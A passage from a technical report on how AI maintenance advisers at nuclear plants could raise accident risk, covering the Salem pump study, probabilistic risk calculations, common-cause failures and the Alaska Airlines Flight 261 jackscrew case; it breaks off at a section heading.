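The $34 is the revenue from one megawatt-hour, and the $134 is an assumed $100 for labour and parts plus the lost $34. When the pumps run 98 per cent of the time, the profit is $30.60 an hour.

The researchers changed each rate by a factor of ten to see which mattered. Fewer failures or faster repairs raised the profit to $33.50. Scheduling a tenth as much preventive maintenance raised it to $30.70. A real plant could not cut nine-tenths of its preventive maintenance and come out ahead. In the model it can, because the failure rate is a separate input that stays the same however little maintenance the plant does.

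The model is also "memoryless", meaning it assumes that a newly overhauled pump and one that has run for ten years are equally likely to fail in the next hour. If that were true, replacing old pumps would be pointless. Goss and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption makes the calculation simpler but somewhat less accurate. They concluded only that the schedule was already close to optimal and that changing the intervals would hardly affect profit.

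#### Recommendation and savings

The recommended intervals came from a separate exercise in which engineers reviewed ten years of work orders and compared Salem's schedule with those of other plants. They proposed overhauling the pumps and replacing the motors every nine years instead of every six, and checking vibration by hand every six months instead of every three, until continuous monitoring could take over. They did not change six other tasks, and they gave the longer overhaul interval as one reason to keep several of these, including underwater inspections and oil analysis.

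Goss and colleagues estimated a net saving of about $4.37 million from 2021 to 2026 if PSEG adopted the changes. The estimate covers labour and materials, but not the cost of extra breakdowns, lost output or plant trips. Much of the saving would come from postponing overhauls due between 2024 and 2026 until after the period ends.

In a follow-up, *Scalable Technologies Achieving Risk-Informed Condition-Based Predictive Maintenance Enhancing the Economic Performance*, Agarwal, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) did include trips. They modelled the whole plant as running at full power, running at reduced power, or tripped. They observed that losing even one circulating pump reduces output and losing enough of them can stop generation. They also let the failure rate depend on the equipment's condition, which addresses the main weakness of the first model. But they treated a trip as lost revenue,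 and wrote that the circulating water system "does not impact plant safety".

The neural network sorted records, but engineers chose the recommended intervals. Salem is still useful evidence because an AI adviser would be given the same records and, very likely, the same objective.

### Records of equipment that was being maintained

Maintenance records show how equipment behaved under the maintenance it received. An adviser that proposes less maintenance has to predict how the equipment would behave at ages it has never reached.

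Suppose a plant has forty identical pumps and services each one every year, and that each service makes the pump as good as new. Engineers often describe equipment lifetimes with the Weibull distribution, which here gives the probability that a pump fails within t years of its last service as 1 − exp(−(t/8)³). The scale, 8, is the age in years by which about 63 per cent of pumps left unserviced would have failed. The shape, 3, is above 1, which means that pumps wear out, so failure becomes more likely the longer a pump runs. A shape of exactly 1 would mean that age makes no difference.

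Within a year of service, a pump has about a 0.2 per cent chance of failing, so the plant can expect about 0.08 failures a year among its forty pumps. Over ten years that comes to 0.8 failures, with a 46 per cent chance of none. The software's data may therefore show ten years of servicing, at considerable cost, and no failures.

If the plant switches to servicing every four years, each pump has a chance of nearly 12 per cent of failing before its next service. Expected failures rise to about 1.2 a year, roughly 15 times as many, but not immediately. If staff service all forty pumps just before the change, expected failures stay at 0.08 in the first year, then rise to about 0.5 in the second, 1.4 in the third and 2.6 in the fourth. A manager who reviewed the new schedule after twelve months would probably consider it a success.

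More cautious statistics would not have prevented the software's mistake. The forty pumps ran for ten years without a failure, which is 400 pump-years. An analyst who assumed a constant failure rate, as the first Salem model does, could be 95 per cent confident that the pumps would have no more than about 0.3 failures a year in total, whatever the service interval. The true figure with servicing every four years is four times that. The assumption can't be checked against the data, because no pump has run for more than a year without service. Pumps that never wore out could have produced the same record, and for them the longer interval would have been harmless.

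Salem's records have the same limitation in a milder form. The official overhaul interval for the pumps was six years, but staff had most recently replaced them after about 4.6 years on average, because they combined the replacements with other work. PSEG had also been replacing bronze parts with a more corrosion-resistant alloy, one pump at a time, since 2013. The first upgraded pump ran for almost six years without recorded degradation, which is encouraging, but no upgraded pump could have run for nine years by the time the team made its recommendation in 2020.

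The team filled the gap with other plants' schedules, which was reasonable because some plants do wait longer between pump overhauls. The industry average for similar pumps was about 14 years. The average at four sites near salt water was almost seven years, and two of those sites waited eight. Goss and colleagues argued that the better alloy justified nine years at Salem. They may be right, but the comparison used planned intervals, not the number of pumps that failed under each one.

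### Costs that leave out the safety barriers

Software that minimises cost will cut a task whenever the task costs more than the losses it prevents, so its recommendations depend on which losses the developers include. In the Salem work, they included labour, parts and lost output. *Markov Process to Evaluate the Value Proposition of a Risk-Informed Predictive Maintenance*, another INL report on the system, also values the strategy by the revenue gained or lost through changes in plant availability.

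Lost output gives an owner a strong reason to avoid trips. At $34 a megawatt-hour, a 1,100-megawatt reactor loses about $900,000 of revenue for each day it is off. The projected saving at Salem averages about $730,000 a year across both reactors, so one extra day-long trip each year would more than cancel it. If software accounted for lost output correctly, it would reject, on commercial grounds alone, many of the cuts that endanger a reactor's safety margin.

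However, a trip costs the plant's owner more the longer the plant stays off, while the safety barriers have to work whether the plant restarts the next morning or a month later. If cutting maintenance would save $2 million a year and cause one extra day-long trip, the software would recommend the cut. Its calculation would not include the extra challenge to the safety barriers, although an analyst could begin to estimate that from the trip rate already in Agarwal and colleagues' model.

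### Failures too rare to learn from

The Salem risk model counted every repair as a failure. Most of the 223 repair orders for the pumps concerned corrosion, leaking seals, clogged pipes and similar problems, and at least 16 described degraded pump performance. Degraded performance matters most, but if those 16 orders had doubled to 32, the total would have risen by only 7 per cent, and a model built on the total would hardly have changed.

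An adviser that learns to recognise particular faults needs examples of each. *Integrated Risk-Informed Condition Based Maintenance Capability and Automated Platform* (Yarlett, Diggans and colleagues, 2021), a later report from the project, describes a classifier trained on faults such as clogged air intakes, misaligned shafts and fouling in the condenser's water boxes. The classifier can't learn the signs of a fault that the plant has never had. Agarwal and colleagues simulated a pump and motor to generate data for faults with little or no history. At the time of their report, the simulation reproduced the main vibration frequencies of a well-aligned pump, and they planned to simulate misalignment next.

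A plant trip caused by the circulating water system is rarer still, because several pumps have to be out at once. Suppose a plant trips when three of its six pumps are out. If longer maintenance intervals leave each pump out of service twice as often, the chance of losing three at once rises about eightfold, even if the pumps fail independently. It could rise by more if they all wear at the same rate on the same extended schedule. An adviser that judges each pump separately would report only that each one is out twice as often.

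### Inspection findings that end with the task

Staff also learn what condition a pump is in when they overhaul it. When staff at Salem removed pump 12B in 2010, they found a cracked impeller and a broken flange on the inlet. They found damage or another unsatisfactory condition in at least five of the 28 planned pump replacements over the decade, although none of the pumps had failed completely. Overhauling pumps every nine years instead of every six gives staff a third fewer chances to find such damage.

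Fewer overhauls produce fewer reports of degradation, and software that learns from work orders may then treat the lack of reports as a sign that the pump is in good condition. This strengthens the case for the next extension. Salem had already extended the overhaul interval from three years to six after changing the pumps' material, and its stated goal was nine or ultimately twelve. Each extension might be justified, but each is based on fewer inspections than the one before. The same pattern preceded the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000.

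The Salem team kept the underwater inspections at 18 months, which preserved a source of evidence that didn't depend on the overhauls. In 2018, for instance, divers had found loose bolts on the inlet of pump 23A, and pieces came away when they tightened the bolts. An adviser that considered each task on its own might have cut both the overhaul and the inspection, since both usually find nothing.

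### One model across a fleet

Sharing a model between plants partly makes up for the shortage of failures, because a plant with few of its own can use a model trained on its neighbours' data. Agarwal and colleagues trained separate models on data from different Salem pumps, merged them, and applied the result to the neighbouring Hope Creek plant. Nuclearn's founders want to go further, with a marketplace where utilities share or buy trained models.

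But a shared model also repeats its errors at every plant. If bad advice adds one trip every five years at each of the 94 US reactors, the fleet has about 19 extra trips a year. Comparing one plant with another won't reveal the problem, because they have all made the same change.

Something similar can happen without a shared model if every plant uses the industry average as its guide. Goss and colleagues say that a plant that does a task more often than average is probably doing too much, and one that does it less often is probably doing too little, but they considered only whether to keep an interval or lengthen it. Salem calibrated its protective relays every six years, against an average of about four for similar work. The team took this as a reason not to lengthen the interval, but recommended keeping it at six years. In 15 of 27 work orders for calibrating pressure switches, a switch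 was out of calibration or needed replacing, and that interval also stayed the same. If every plant that does a task more often than average cuts back, and no plant that does it less often does more, the average interval keeps growing as plants consult it, and software could make this happen much faster than a committee of engineers could.

### When less maintenance is better

The case for cutting maintenance is stronger than it might seem from these errors. Between overhauls, sensors can find faults that a fixed schedule would miss. In 2017, Salem's pump 13A drew less current than expected, and an underwater inspection found it badly worn. Staff dealt with the wear before the pump failed in service. They also replaced pump 11A in 2013 and a motor in 2017 because of excess vibration.

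Software could do this kind of monitoring continuously. Agarwal and colleagues report that their models identify specific faults with a "high degree of confidence", and Yarlett and colleagues designed a process that automatically issues a work order when a fault starts to develop. Both groups worked with past data, including a fault in pump 11B in April 2020, so their results are better evidence for recognising known faults than for preventing new ones. *Continuous Time Markov Chain Model*, a paper on the same system, concludes that predictive maintenance can improve a plant's economic performance if it does not cost too much.

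Maintenance also introduces faults. Among Salem's 23 work orders for replacing motors, two recorded a failure. One motor failed at the end of 2008 after being installed earlier that year. The other began to smoke in 2011 when staff put its pump back into service after maintenance. A third motor vibrated in 2010 because of how staff had aligned it. Three cases can't establish a rate, and the records don't prove that the work caused the first two, but the cases fit the common experience that machines are vulnerable just after someone has taken them apart.

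Suppose that 3 per cent of services on the forty pumps introduce a fault that soon stops the pump. Yearly servicing then causes 1.2 failures a year, on top of the 0.08 from wear, for a total of about 1.3. Servicing every two years lowers the total to about 0.9, so an adviser that recommended it would reduce the load on the plant's safety barriers. Servicing every four years raises the total to about 1.5, which is more than under the plant's original yearly schedule.

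The plant's records would support the first step but wouldn't show the danger of the second. Under yearly servicing, more than nine in ten failures come from the maintenance itself, because the pumps never get old enough to wear out. Software that extrapolated this pattern would predict about 0.4 failures a year with servicing every four years, roughly a quarter of the true number. To find when wear becomes the main cause of failures, it would need measurements of wear taken when staff open the pumps, including some pumps that have run longer than usual.

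## How to calculate the extra load on safety barriers

Bad maintenance advice can change how often upsets occur at a plant and how likely the safety barriers are to fail afterwards. An analyst can estimate the extra risk by changing the corresponding numbers in the plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) and recalculating.

### Core damage frequency

The main result of a reactor's PRA is its core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. It is a sum over all the initiating events:

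CDF = f₁ × CCDP₁ + f₂ × CCDP₂ + f₃ × CCDP₃ + …

Here f is the number of times an initiating event occurs per year, on average, and CCDP, the conditional core damage probability, is the probability of core damage given that the event has occurred. To find the CCDP, the analyst adds the probabilities of all the paths through the event tree that end in core damage. Suppose feedwater fails after one turbine trip in 10,000, and feed and bleed then fails one time in 100. If we ignore the rare case in which the reactor does not trip, the CCDP is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million (10⁻⁶).

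Neglecting the turbine raises f only for turbine trips, but neglecting the feedwater pumps raises the CCDP for every upset after which the plant needs them.

### How often US reactors trip

US nuclear plants must report unplanned reactor trips to the NRC. Johnson and Ma (2023), in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, sorted the reports from 1988 to 2022 into sixteen groups. Turbine trips fall under "general transients", along with manual trips, spurious reactor trips and partial losses of feedwater. This group covers trips whose cause does not directly impair the plant's ability to remove decay heat.

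| Initiating event | Baseline rate per year of reactor operation | About once every |
|---|---|---|
| General transient, boiling-water reactor | 0.56 | 1.8 years |
| General transient, pressurised water reactor | 0.43 | 2.3 years |
| Loss of offsite power | 0.029 | 34 years |
| Loss of the condenser, pressurised water reactor | 0.025 | 40 years |
| Loss of main feedwater | 0.022 | 46 years |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 0.0018 | 560 years |

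The baselines come from periods of roughly steady rates, all ending in 2020. In 2022, the rates of general transients were lower, at 0.44 for boiling-water reactors and 0.37 for pressurised water reactors. More recent counts do not suggest a large change. According to the trade site NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, the US fleet has averaged 41 scrams a year over the last five full years, a little over 0.4 per reactor.

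Trips used to be much more common. Johnson and Ma's counts give about 1.1 general transients a year at pressurised water reactors from 1988 to 2012 and 0.48 from 2013 to 2022. An adviser that added one trip in ten years would undo only a small part of that improvement.

Standard risk models would be slow to reflect the change. The initiating-event frequencies in the NRC's plant models use industry data up to 2020, and the next update is planned for around 2026, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases* (2024). *Improving Nuclear Power Plant Safety Assessment*, a review of methods by Tyas, Hermansyah and colleagues (2026), notes that static generic data may not fully reflect changes in how plants operate and maintain their equipment. If a plant installed a maintenance adviser in 2024, its analysts would have to estimate the new trip rate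 themselves and enter it by hand.

### Plain and complicated trips

The NRC calculates a CCDP for real events to find accident "precursors", events that brought a plant closer to core damage than usual. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an upset normally counts as a precursor if its CCDP is above 10⁻⁶. If an unrecoverable loss of feedwater or of the condenser would have a higher CCDP at that plant, the NRC uses that higher figure as the threshold.

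Plain trips, in which no safety-related equipment is lost, have fallen below the threshold since 1988. The NRC does not give a typical CCDP for them, so the round figure of 10⁻⁶ used below is an assumption. The true value at a particular plant could be several times lower or higher.

The NRC looks more closely at complicated trips. At a pressurised water reactor, these include trips in which two or more control rods fail to insert, a safety-related electrical bus loses power, or part of the auxiliary feedwater system (the backup supply to the steam generators) is out for maintenance.

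In 2024, a main transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire, and the reactor tripped. The fire damaged a second transformer, so half of the plant's safety equipment had to run on a diesel generator. The feedwater valves switched to manual control, and operators had to reduce the flow themselves. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, puts the CCDP at 6 × 10⁻⁶. At South Texas Unit 1, a loss of offsite power tripped the reactor the same year, with a CCDP of 4 × 10⁻⁶. Only the South Texas event counted as a precursor, because Waterford's CCDP was below that plant's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

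Waterford's threshold is the CCDP for losing both feedwater and the condenser with no way to restore them. One such loss carries as much risk as 18 plain trips at 10⁻⁶ each, so one every 180 years would add as much to the CDF as an extra plain trip every ten years. The kind of upset that advice causes can therefore matter more than the number of upsets. At Salem, for example, losing enough circulating water pumps trips the turbine and disables the condenser at the same time.

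Most of the risk comes from a few bad events. Hunter counted 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, and two of them, both losses of offsite power, made up about 65 per cent of the total risk.

### The turbine-trip calculation

Suppose a reactor has 0.2 turbine trips a year, each with a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 10⁻⁶. The trips then contribute 2 × 10⁻⁷ a year to the plant's core damage frequency. Bad advice could raise the number of trips to 0.3 a year, triple the CCDP, or do both.

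| Effect of the advice | Turbine trips a year | CCDP | CDF from turbine trips, per year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| More trips | 0.3 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Weaker barriers | 0.2 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Both | 0.3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ |

The two separate increases add up to 5 × 10⁻⁷, but the combined increase is 7 × 10⁻⁷. The remaining 2 × 10⁻⁷ arises because the barriers are also weaker during the extra trips (0.1 extra trips a year × an extra CCDP of 2 × 10⁻⁶). If one department estimated the effect on trips and another the effect on barriers, adding their results would miss this part.

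Extra trips alone have a small effect. An increase of 10⁻⁷ a year means one more core damage accident in ten million years of reactor operation. If all 94 US reactors followed the same bad advice, the fleet could expect one more accident in about 100,000 years. Even the combined increase per reactor is below 10⁻⁶ a year, which US guidance generally treats as very small.

In the example, weaker barriers add more risk than extra trips only because the CCDP triples while the number of trips rises by half. Equal percentage changes would have equal effects. Tripling is a strong assumption. If plain trips have a CCDP of 10⁻⁶, 40 per cent of all turbine trips would have to be as bad as Waterford's to raise the average to 3 × 10⁻⁶. But the average would also be about 3 × 10⁻⁶ if just 2 per cent of trips had a CCDP of 10⁻⁴.

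The calculation is too optimistic in one respect: it counts the weaker barriers only when the turbine trips, but the same pumps and crew also handle other upsets. If the CCDP tripled for all general transients at a pressurised water reactor, which occur 0.43 times a year, the CDF would rise by about 9 × 10⁻⁷ even without extra trips. With 0.1 extra turbine trips a year as well, the increase would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

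### The same calculation for a single barrier

Outside nuclear power, engineers often work with one barrier at a time. When nothing else can stop the upset, the formula is the one from the hydrogen example:

accident rate ≈ challenge rate × PFD

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that one barrier fails when it is needed, while the conditional core damage probability (CCDP) covers all of a reactor's barriers together. Much of the PFD comes from failures that nobody notices. For example, a valve that stands open for months may have seized, and staff will not find out until they test it or need it to close.

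Suppose such failures occur at a rate of λ per year and staff test the barrier every T years. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λT. On average, the failure happens halfway through the interval, so the barrier is out of action for half of it. The PFD is therefore about λT/2. The NRC's handbook for its risk analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), uses the same reasoning to estimate how long a component had been out of action. One of its rules is to take half the period in question and add the repair time.

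With 0.02 hidden failures a year and a yearly test, the PFD is 0.01. One challenge a year then leads to about 0.01 accidents a year, or one every hundred years. If staff tested the barrier every three years, the PFD would be 0.03. If the challenge rate also rose by half, accidents would be four and a half times as frequent, the same ratio as in the reactor example.

### Challenges as tests

Each challenge also tests the barrier. A barrier that has just worked was evidently not broken, so the more challenges a plant has, the more its operators know about the state of its barriers. The simple formula ignores this and gives impossible results when challenges are frequent. With 100 challenges a year, it predicts one accident a year, although the barrier fails only once in 50 years.

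A fuller formula removes the problem. If the barrier fails when a time u remains until the next test, an accident follows unless no challenge arrives in that time. For challenges that arrive at random at a rate of δ per year, the probability of none is e^(−δu). Averaging over all the moments at which the barrier might fail gives:

accident rate = λ[1 − (1 − e^(−δT))/(δT)]

This holds for a single barrier as long as λT is small. For λ = 0.02 a year and T = 1 year, the two formulas compare as follows:

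| Challenges a year (δ) | Accidents a year, simple formula | Accidents a year, fuller formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.0074 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.0198 |

The accident rate levels off near λ, at one accident in 50 years. So the objection is partly right, because going from 10 challenges a year to 100 adds little risk. But the rate levels off because almost every failure of the barrier already leads to an accident. A challenge nearly always arrives before the next test, and it reveals the failure by causing the accident that the barrier was there to prevent.

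Functional-safety standards rate a barrier by its probability of failure on demand (PFD) if it is challenged at most once a year, and by how often it fails dangerously if it is challenged more often. An adviser that increased the challenges to a barrier from one a year to ten would therefore also change which rating applies.

Challenges help more when there are two barriers and either can stop the upset alone. If one has failed, the other stops the upset, and staff can then find and repair the failed one. For two independent barriers with the same failure rate and yearly test, the accident rate rises to a peak of about 0.00011 a year at three challenges a year, then falls as challenges become more frequent, to about 0.00006 a year at ten. This assumes that staff always find and repair a single failure after a challenge.

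Turbine trips are too rare for a reactor to benefit in this way. An increase from 0.2 to 0.3 challenges a year raises the accident rate of the two barriers by 43 per cent, nearly as much as the simple formula predicts. If staff already test a pump every three months, one more trip in ten years adds one unplanned test to forty planned ones.

Even frequent challenges help only if they exercise the part that has failed. After an ordinary trip, a pump may run at low flow for an hour, which shows little about whether it could run at full flow for a day. Somebody also has to check the equipment afterwards. If the main barrier works and the plant restarts the same evening without that check, a fault in an unused backup will remain. But a real trip can reveal faults that a routine test misses, because it involves the sensors, the power supplies and the crew together.

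### How one adviser can load and weaken the same barrier

The worst result in the turbine-trip calculation occurs only if the same advice both causes more upsets and weakens the barriers that stop them. Even software confined to the turbine hall could do this in several ways.

Low-stakes advice can affect safety equipment most directly through a shared maintenance rule. Suppose the AI adviser recommends greasing a type of motor in the turbine hall every two years instead of every year, and nothing goes wrong there for a while. The engineer responsible for similar motors on the plant's safety pumps then adopts the new interval too, even though the software never gave any advice about safety equipment.

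Longer test intervals have a similar effect. A single barrier's PFD is proportional to T, so testing half as often doubles the PFD. An adviser could easily come to recommend less frequent testing, because most tests find nothing wrong and each one costs money.

Neglected equipment can also cause an upset and disable a barrier at the same time. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Identification of common cause initiating events using the NEA IRS database* examined reports of such events and found that the systems that deal with accidents often depend on the same support systems, above all electrical power and control equipment. A plant's own power supply sometimes deteriorated because protective devices were faulty or acted when they should not have. At Salem, the engineers reviewed the intervals for tasks that included calibrating protective relays.

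The NRC described a trip at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas in which ice built up on the screens of the circulating water system, the pressure in the condenser rose, and operators had to trip the reactor by hand from about 80 per cent power. Ice also forced them to shut down a pump in the essential service water system, which cools safety equipment. Then the packing failed on an auxiliary feedwater pump, for reasons unrelated to the ice, putting it out of service for nine hours. Cold weather rather than maintenance advice started the sequence, but it shows how a trip that begins in the turbine's cooling water can put demands on safety barriers that are already short of equipment.

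Extra trips also wear out the barriers, since each trip starts pumps, moves valves and heats or cools pipes quickly. Suppose a barrier's hidden failure rate is 0.02 a year, plus 0.01 for each challenge it receives per year. By the simple formula, raising the challenge rate from 0.2 to 0.3 a year would then increase accidents by 57 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without wear. Wear therefore adds little to the effect of the trips at a reactor, but it would matter more for a barrier that has to act every week.

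Finally, the crew may have less time to recover. Decay heat is greatest just after the reactor shuts down, so losing feedwater at the moment of the trip leaves operators less time to start feed and bleed than losing it two hours later. Poor maintenance of the main feedwater pumps makes the earlier loss more likely, because a pump failure can cause the trip. The crew is also busier when several things go wrong together, as at Waterford. A PRA includes the probability that operators fail at each task, and analysts would need to raise those probabilities for these trips.

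### Common-cause failures

Plants often install two or more of the same safety component so that one can fail without consequence. This works well if the failures are independent. In a common-cause failure, two or more components fail from a shared cause, such as a design flaw, a flood or a mistake that technicians repeat on each one.

The alpha factor is one measure of how often components fail together. For a pair, it is the fraction of failure events in which both fail. The industry value for US emergency diesel generators, which power a plant when it loses its outside supply, is 0.0138, or about one event in 72.

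Common-cause failures can easily dominate the risk even when they are rare. Suppose two components each have 0.02 hidden failures a year and are tested together once a year. If they fail independently, the probability that both are out when needed is about 0.00013. The pair also has just under 0.04 failure events a year, and if 1.38 per cent of those disable both components, there are about 0.00054 double failures a year. These last half a year on average before the next test, which adds about 0.00027 to the probability. Common causes therefore account for two-thirds of the pair's probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.0004.

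Maintenance advice can change this total in more than one way. If a shared rule doubled the alpha factor, the PFD would rise by about two-thirds. If staff tested both components every two years instead of every year, the PFD would be about 2.7 times as high, because the chance of two independent failures grows with the square of the time between tests.

Common-cause failures also remove most of the benefit of challenges as tests, because neither component is working to stop the upset. At ten challenges a year, common-cause failures of this pair would cause about 0.0005 accidents a year, almost eight times as many as independent failures.

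### The University of Illinois diesel-generator study

Two generators rarely fail at once, so the industry's alpha factor comes from sparse data that cannot show the effect of one plant's maintenance. In *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Bui, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate the factor from physical causes instead. The US Department of Energy and the reactor operator Constellation funded the work at the University of Illinois.

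The researchers reviewed plant event reports from 2013 to 2025 and chose one weak point, a brass coupling in the lubricating-oil system of a diesel generator's turbocharger. Vibration can crack the coupling through metal fatigue, especially if technicians have left it misaligned. When the crack goes right through the wall, oil leaks out and the model counts the generator as failed.

They simulated this coupling on two generators over 40 years, in 12-hour steps. One part of the model calculated how cracks start and grow. Another used a small event tree to represent whether maintenance staff notice the damage during inspections and tests, whether they decide to act, and whether the repair is imperfect. The two parts exchanged results throughout, so an imperfect repair made the simulated crack grow faster. At each step the program recorded how many generators had failed.

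The simulated alpha factor averaged about 0.0023, a sixth of the industry value. This estimate is uncertain, but under the distribution Bui and colleagues fitted to their results, the factor has only about a 5 per cent chance of exceeding 0.005.

This does not mean that generators are six times less likely to fail together than analysts thought. The result applies to one coupling, and only one of the 52 generator failures in the industry data involved it. The researchers therefore took a weighted average, with the simulated factor for that failure and the industry factor for the other 51:

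(1 × 0.0023 + 51 × 0.0138) / 52 ≈ 0.0136

That is 1.6 per cent below the industry value. If the coupling stood for a wider group of three failures, the combined factor would be 0.0131, which is 4.8 per cent below the industry value. Both reductions may be slightly too large, because the industry factor describes all the failures together. If one kind is less likely to affect both generators, the other kinds should be a little more likely to.

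The sensitivity analysis is more useful for maintenance advice. Bui and colleagues measured how much each uncertain input contributed to the uncertainty in the alpha factor. The probability of an imperfect repair contributed most, well ahead of the physical properties of the crack. This supports the claim that the alpha factor depends strongly on a repair probability that nobody knows well. Bui and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that maintenance is the main driver of joint failures in their model. They also had no direct data on joint failures to check the simulation against, so they used a statistical method to set bounds on the answer.

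An AI adviser could raise or lower that factor. If it recommends fewer inspections of both generators, cracks have longer to grow in both. But technicians cause the misalignment when they work on the coupling, so advice that avoids unnecessary repairs might make joint failures less likely. The study did not model an AI system or compare maintenance schedules, so its results don't show which effect would be larger.

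### A PRA that includes the AI adviser

The same group's second project, sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, aims to include an AI maintenance adviser and the people who use it in a PRA. The test case is a simplified nuclear plant with a production system that makes electricity and a protection system that has to prevent core damage when production fails. The AI advises on pumps and pipes in the production system, so the case closely resembles the turbine example.

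The model has three linked parts. The first simulates the real equipment, using an NRC computer code to calculate how stress corrosion cracks develop in the pipes. The second is the AI adviser, called a digital twin. It uses a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict how quickly the component will deteriorate. A Markov model then uses this prediction to calculate the probability that the component is in each of several conditions, and the system recommends maintenance.

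The third part represents the maintenance staff. It uses an NRC method that estimates the probability of human error from working conditions, such as time pressure. Existing methods of this kind don't account for trust in an AI system or for how well people can see the reasons behind its advice. Bui and colleagues are adding both factors. They have designed an experiment to vary trust and transparency in a control-room simulator connected to the AI and measure how often people make mistakes.

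Results from the three parts feed into a PRA for safety and into separate models of lost production and cost. This would correct a weakness of the Salem work, which counted only the revenue lost from a trip. With both sets of results, a plant could see whether a schedule that saves money also raises its CDF.

Staff may ignore a correct warning about a cracked pipe if they distrust a good adviser, or stop looking for cracks that a bad adviser has missed if they rely on it. Bui and colleagues describe over-reliance as a source of new kinds of failure, but they do not yet know how strongly it affects error rates. As of July 2026, the project had no results for safety or cost.

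Once it has them, the case study should be able to show how much an adviser changes the number of challenges to the protection system. As described, though, the AI advises only on production equipment. To calculate the combined effect, the researchers would also have to let its advice, or the habits it encourages, affect maintenance of the protection system.

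## What past failures of maintenance optimisation show

Software that advises on maintenance is too new to have an accident record. In older cases, people stretched maintenance intervals or tolerated a faulty instrument while another barrier provided the protection. These cases, none of which involved AI, are evidence of how safety margins can erode, but they cannot show how often AI advice would cause this. The record of US reactor trips is evidence against such erosion, because trips became much rarer while maintenance grew more selective.

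### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000, an Alaska Airlines MD-83 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The pilots lost control after the jackscrew assembly in the tail failed. In this assembly, a long screw turns inside a bronze nut to tilt the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and hold it in position. The nut's threads wear with use, and if they wear away completely, nothing else can hold the stabiliser.

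Two tasks protected the threads. Mechanics greased the screw and nut, which slowed the wear. At longer intervals they did an "end play check", measuring how far the screw could move within the nut to see how much the threads had worn. An assembly could stay in service with up to 0.040 inch of play. If the greasing failed, mechanics had to find the wear through this check before the threads gave way.

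The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), gives the airline's intervals for both tasks. A dash in the table means that the investigators recorded no change.

| Year | Greasing interval, flight hours | End play check interval, flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 500 | – |
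| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | – |
| 1994 | 1,600 | – |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

Between 1987 and 1996, the airline's interval for greasing jackscrews became five times as long, and its interval for checking them for wear nearly doubled. By 1996 both intervals were set in months, 8 for greasing and 30 for checks, regardless of how much the aircraft flew. Jackscrew threads wear with use, so they wore more between checks on aircraft that flew more. No other US airline greased its jackscrews by the calendar without also setting a limit in flight hours.

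#### How the extensions won approval

The investigators could not establish what justification, if any, the airline gave for lengthening the greasing interval in 1988, 1991 and 1994. In 1996 the airline cited the manufacturer's recommendation, which had recently risen to 3,600 hours. The original 1964 specification was 300 to 350 hours, and the first maintenance guides gave 600 to 900. The group that chose 3,600 hours changed the greasing interval as part of a large package of tasks and did not analyse each task individually. It did not consider the earlier 600 to 900 hours, and the design engineers at Boeing, which had taken over the manufacturer, did not know about the change.

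The end play check belonged to a package too. To lengthen the package's interval in 1996, the airline gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a review of defects found on five aircraft from a fleet of just over 40. Two greasing tasks, on wing doors and elevator hinges, had too many recorded defects to be done less often, so the airline gave them shorter intervals. The jackscrew had no significant history of defects, so the airline lengthened the interval for its end play check along with the rest of the package.

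The NTSB objected that a lack of maintenance history should not normally justify doing a critical task less often. Well-maintained equipment also usually has a clean history, as the forty-pump example showed. Five aircraft is a small sample. Investigators later identified three jackscrews in Alaska's fleet with unusually fast wear, including the one that failed. Even if all three had already been wearing fast in 1996, a random sample of five aircraft from 40 would have missed all three about two times in three.

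#### A reading at the limit

In September 1997, a mechanic and an inspector measured the play in the jackscrew of the aircraft that later crashed and recorded 0.040 inch, exactly the limit. They planned to replace the jackscrew, but the airline had no spare in stock and needed the aircraft back within days. Three days later, another shift repeated the check, got 0.033 inch five times, and cancelled the replacement. The lead mechanic on that shift considered the plan inappropriate because the first reading was already within limits. The inspector who had written the plan was less comfortable with a reading at the limit when it would be "another two years before you're going to check it again".

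The protection a wear limit gives depends on the time until the next check. The manufacturer set the 0.040-inch limit in 1967, and its first maintenance guide recommended a check every 3,600 hours. A nut at the limit then had to last another 3,600 hours. Under Alaska Airlines' schedule it had to last about 9,550, so the same limit left a smaller safety margin.

With good greasing, this would hardly have mattered. The expected wear was about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours, and the threads do not start to give way until about 0.093 inch. But in laboratory tests, ungreased samples wore roughly ten times as fast. At that rate, a nut at the limit would reach 0.093 inch after about 5,300 hours, which the original schedule would have caught in time but Alaska's would not.

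The aircraft flew nearly 9,000 hours after the 1997 check and crashed about two months before the next one was due. If the airline had followed the manufacturer's later interval of 7,000 or 7,200 hours, mechanics would have checked the jackscrew at least 1,800 hours before the crash. If the wear was steady, they would have found about 0.08 inch of end play, twice the limit. End play measurements can be wrong by as much as 0.03 inch, but even an error that large would not have hidden the excess.

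#### How much the intervals mattered

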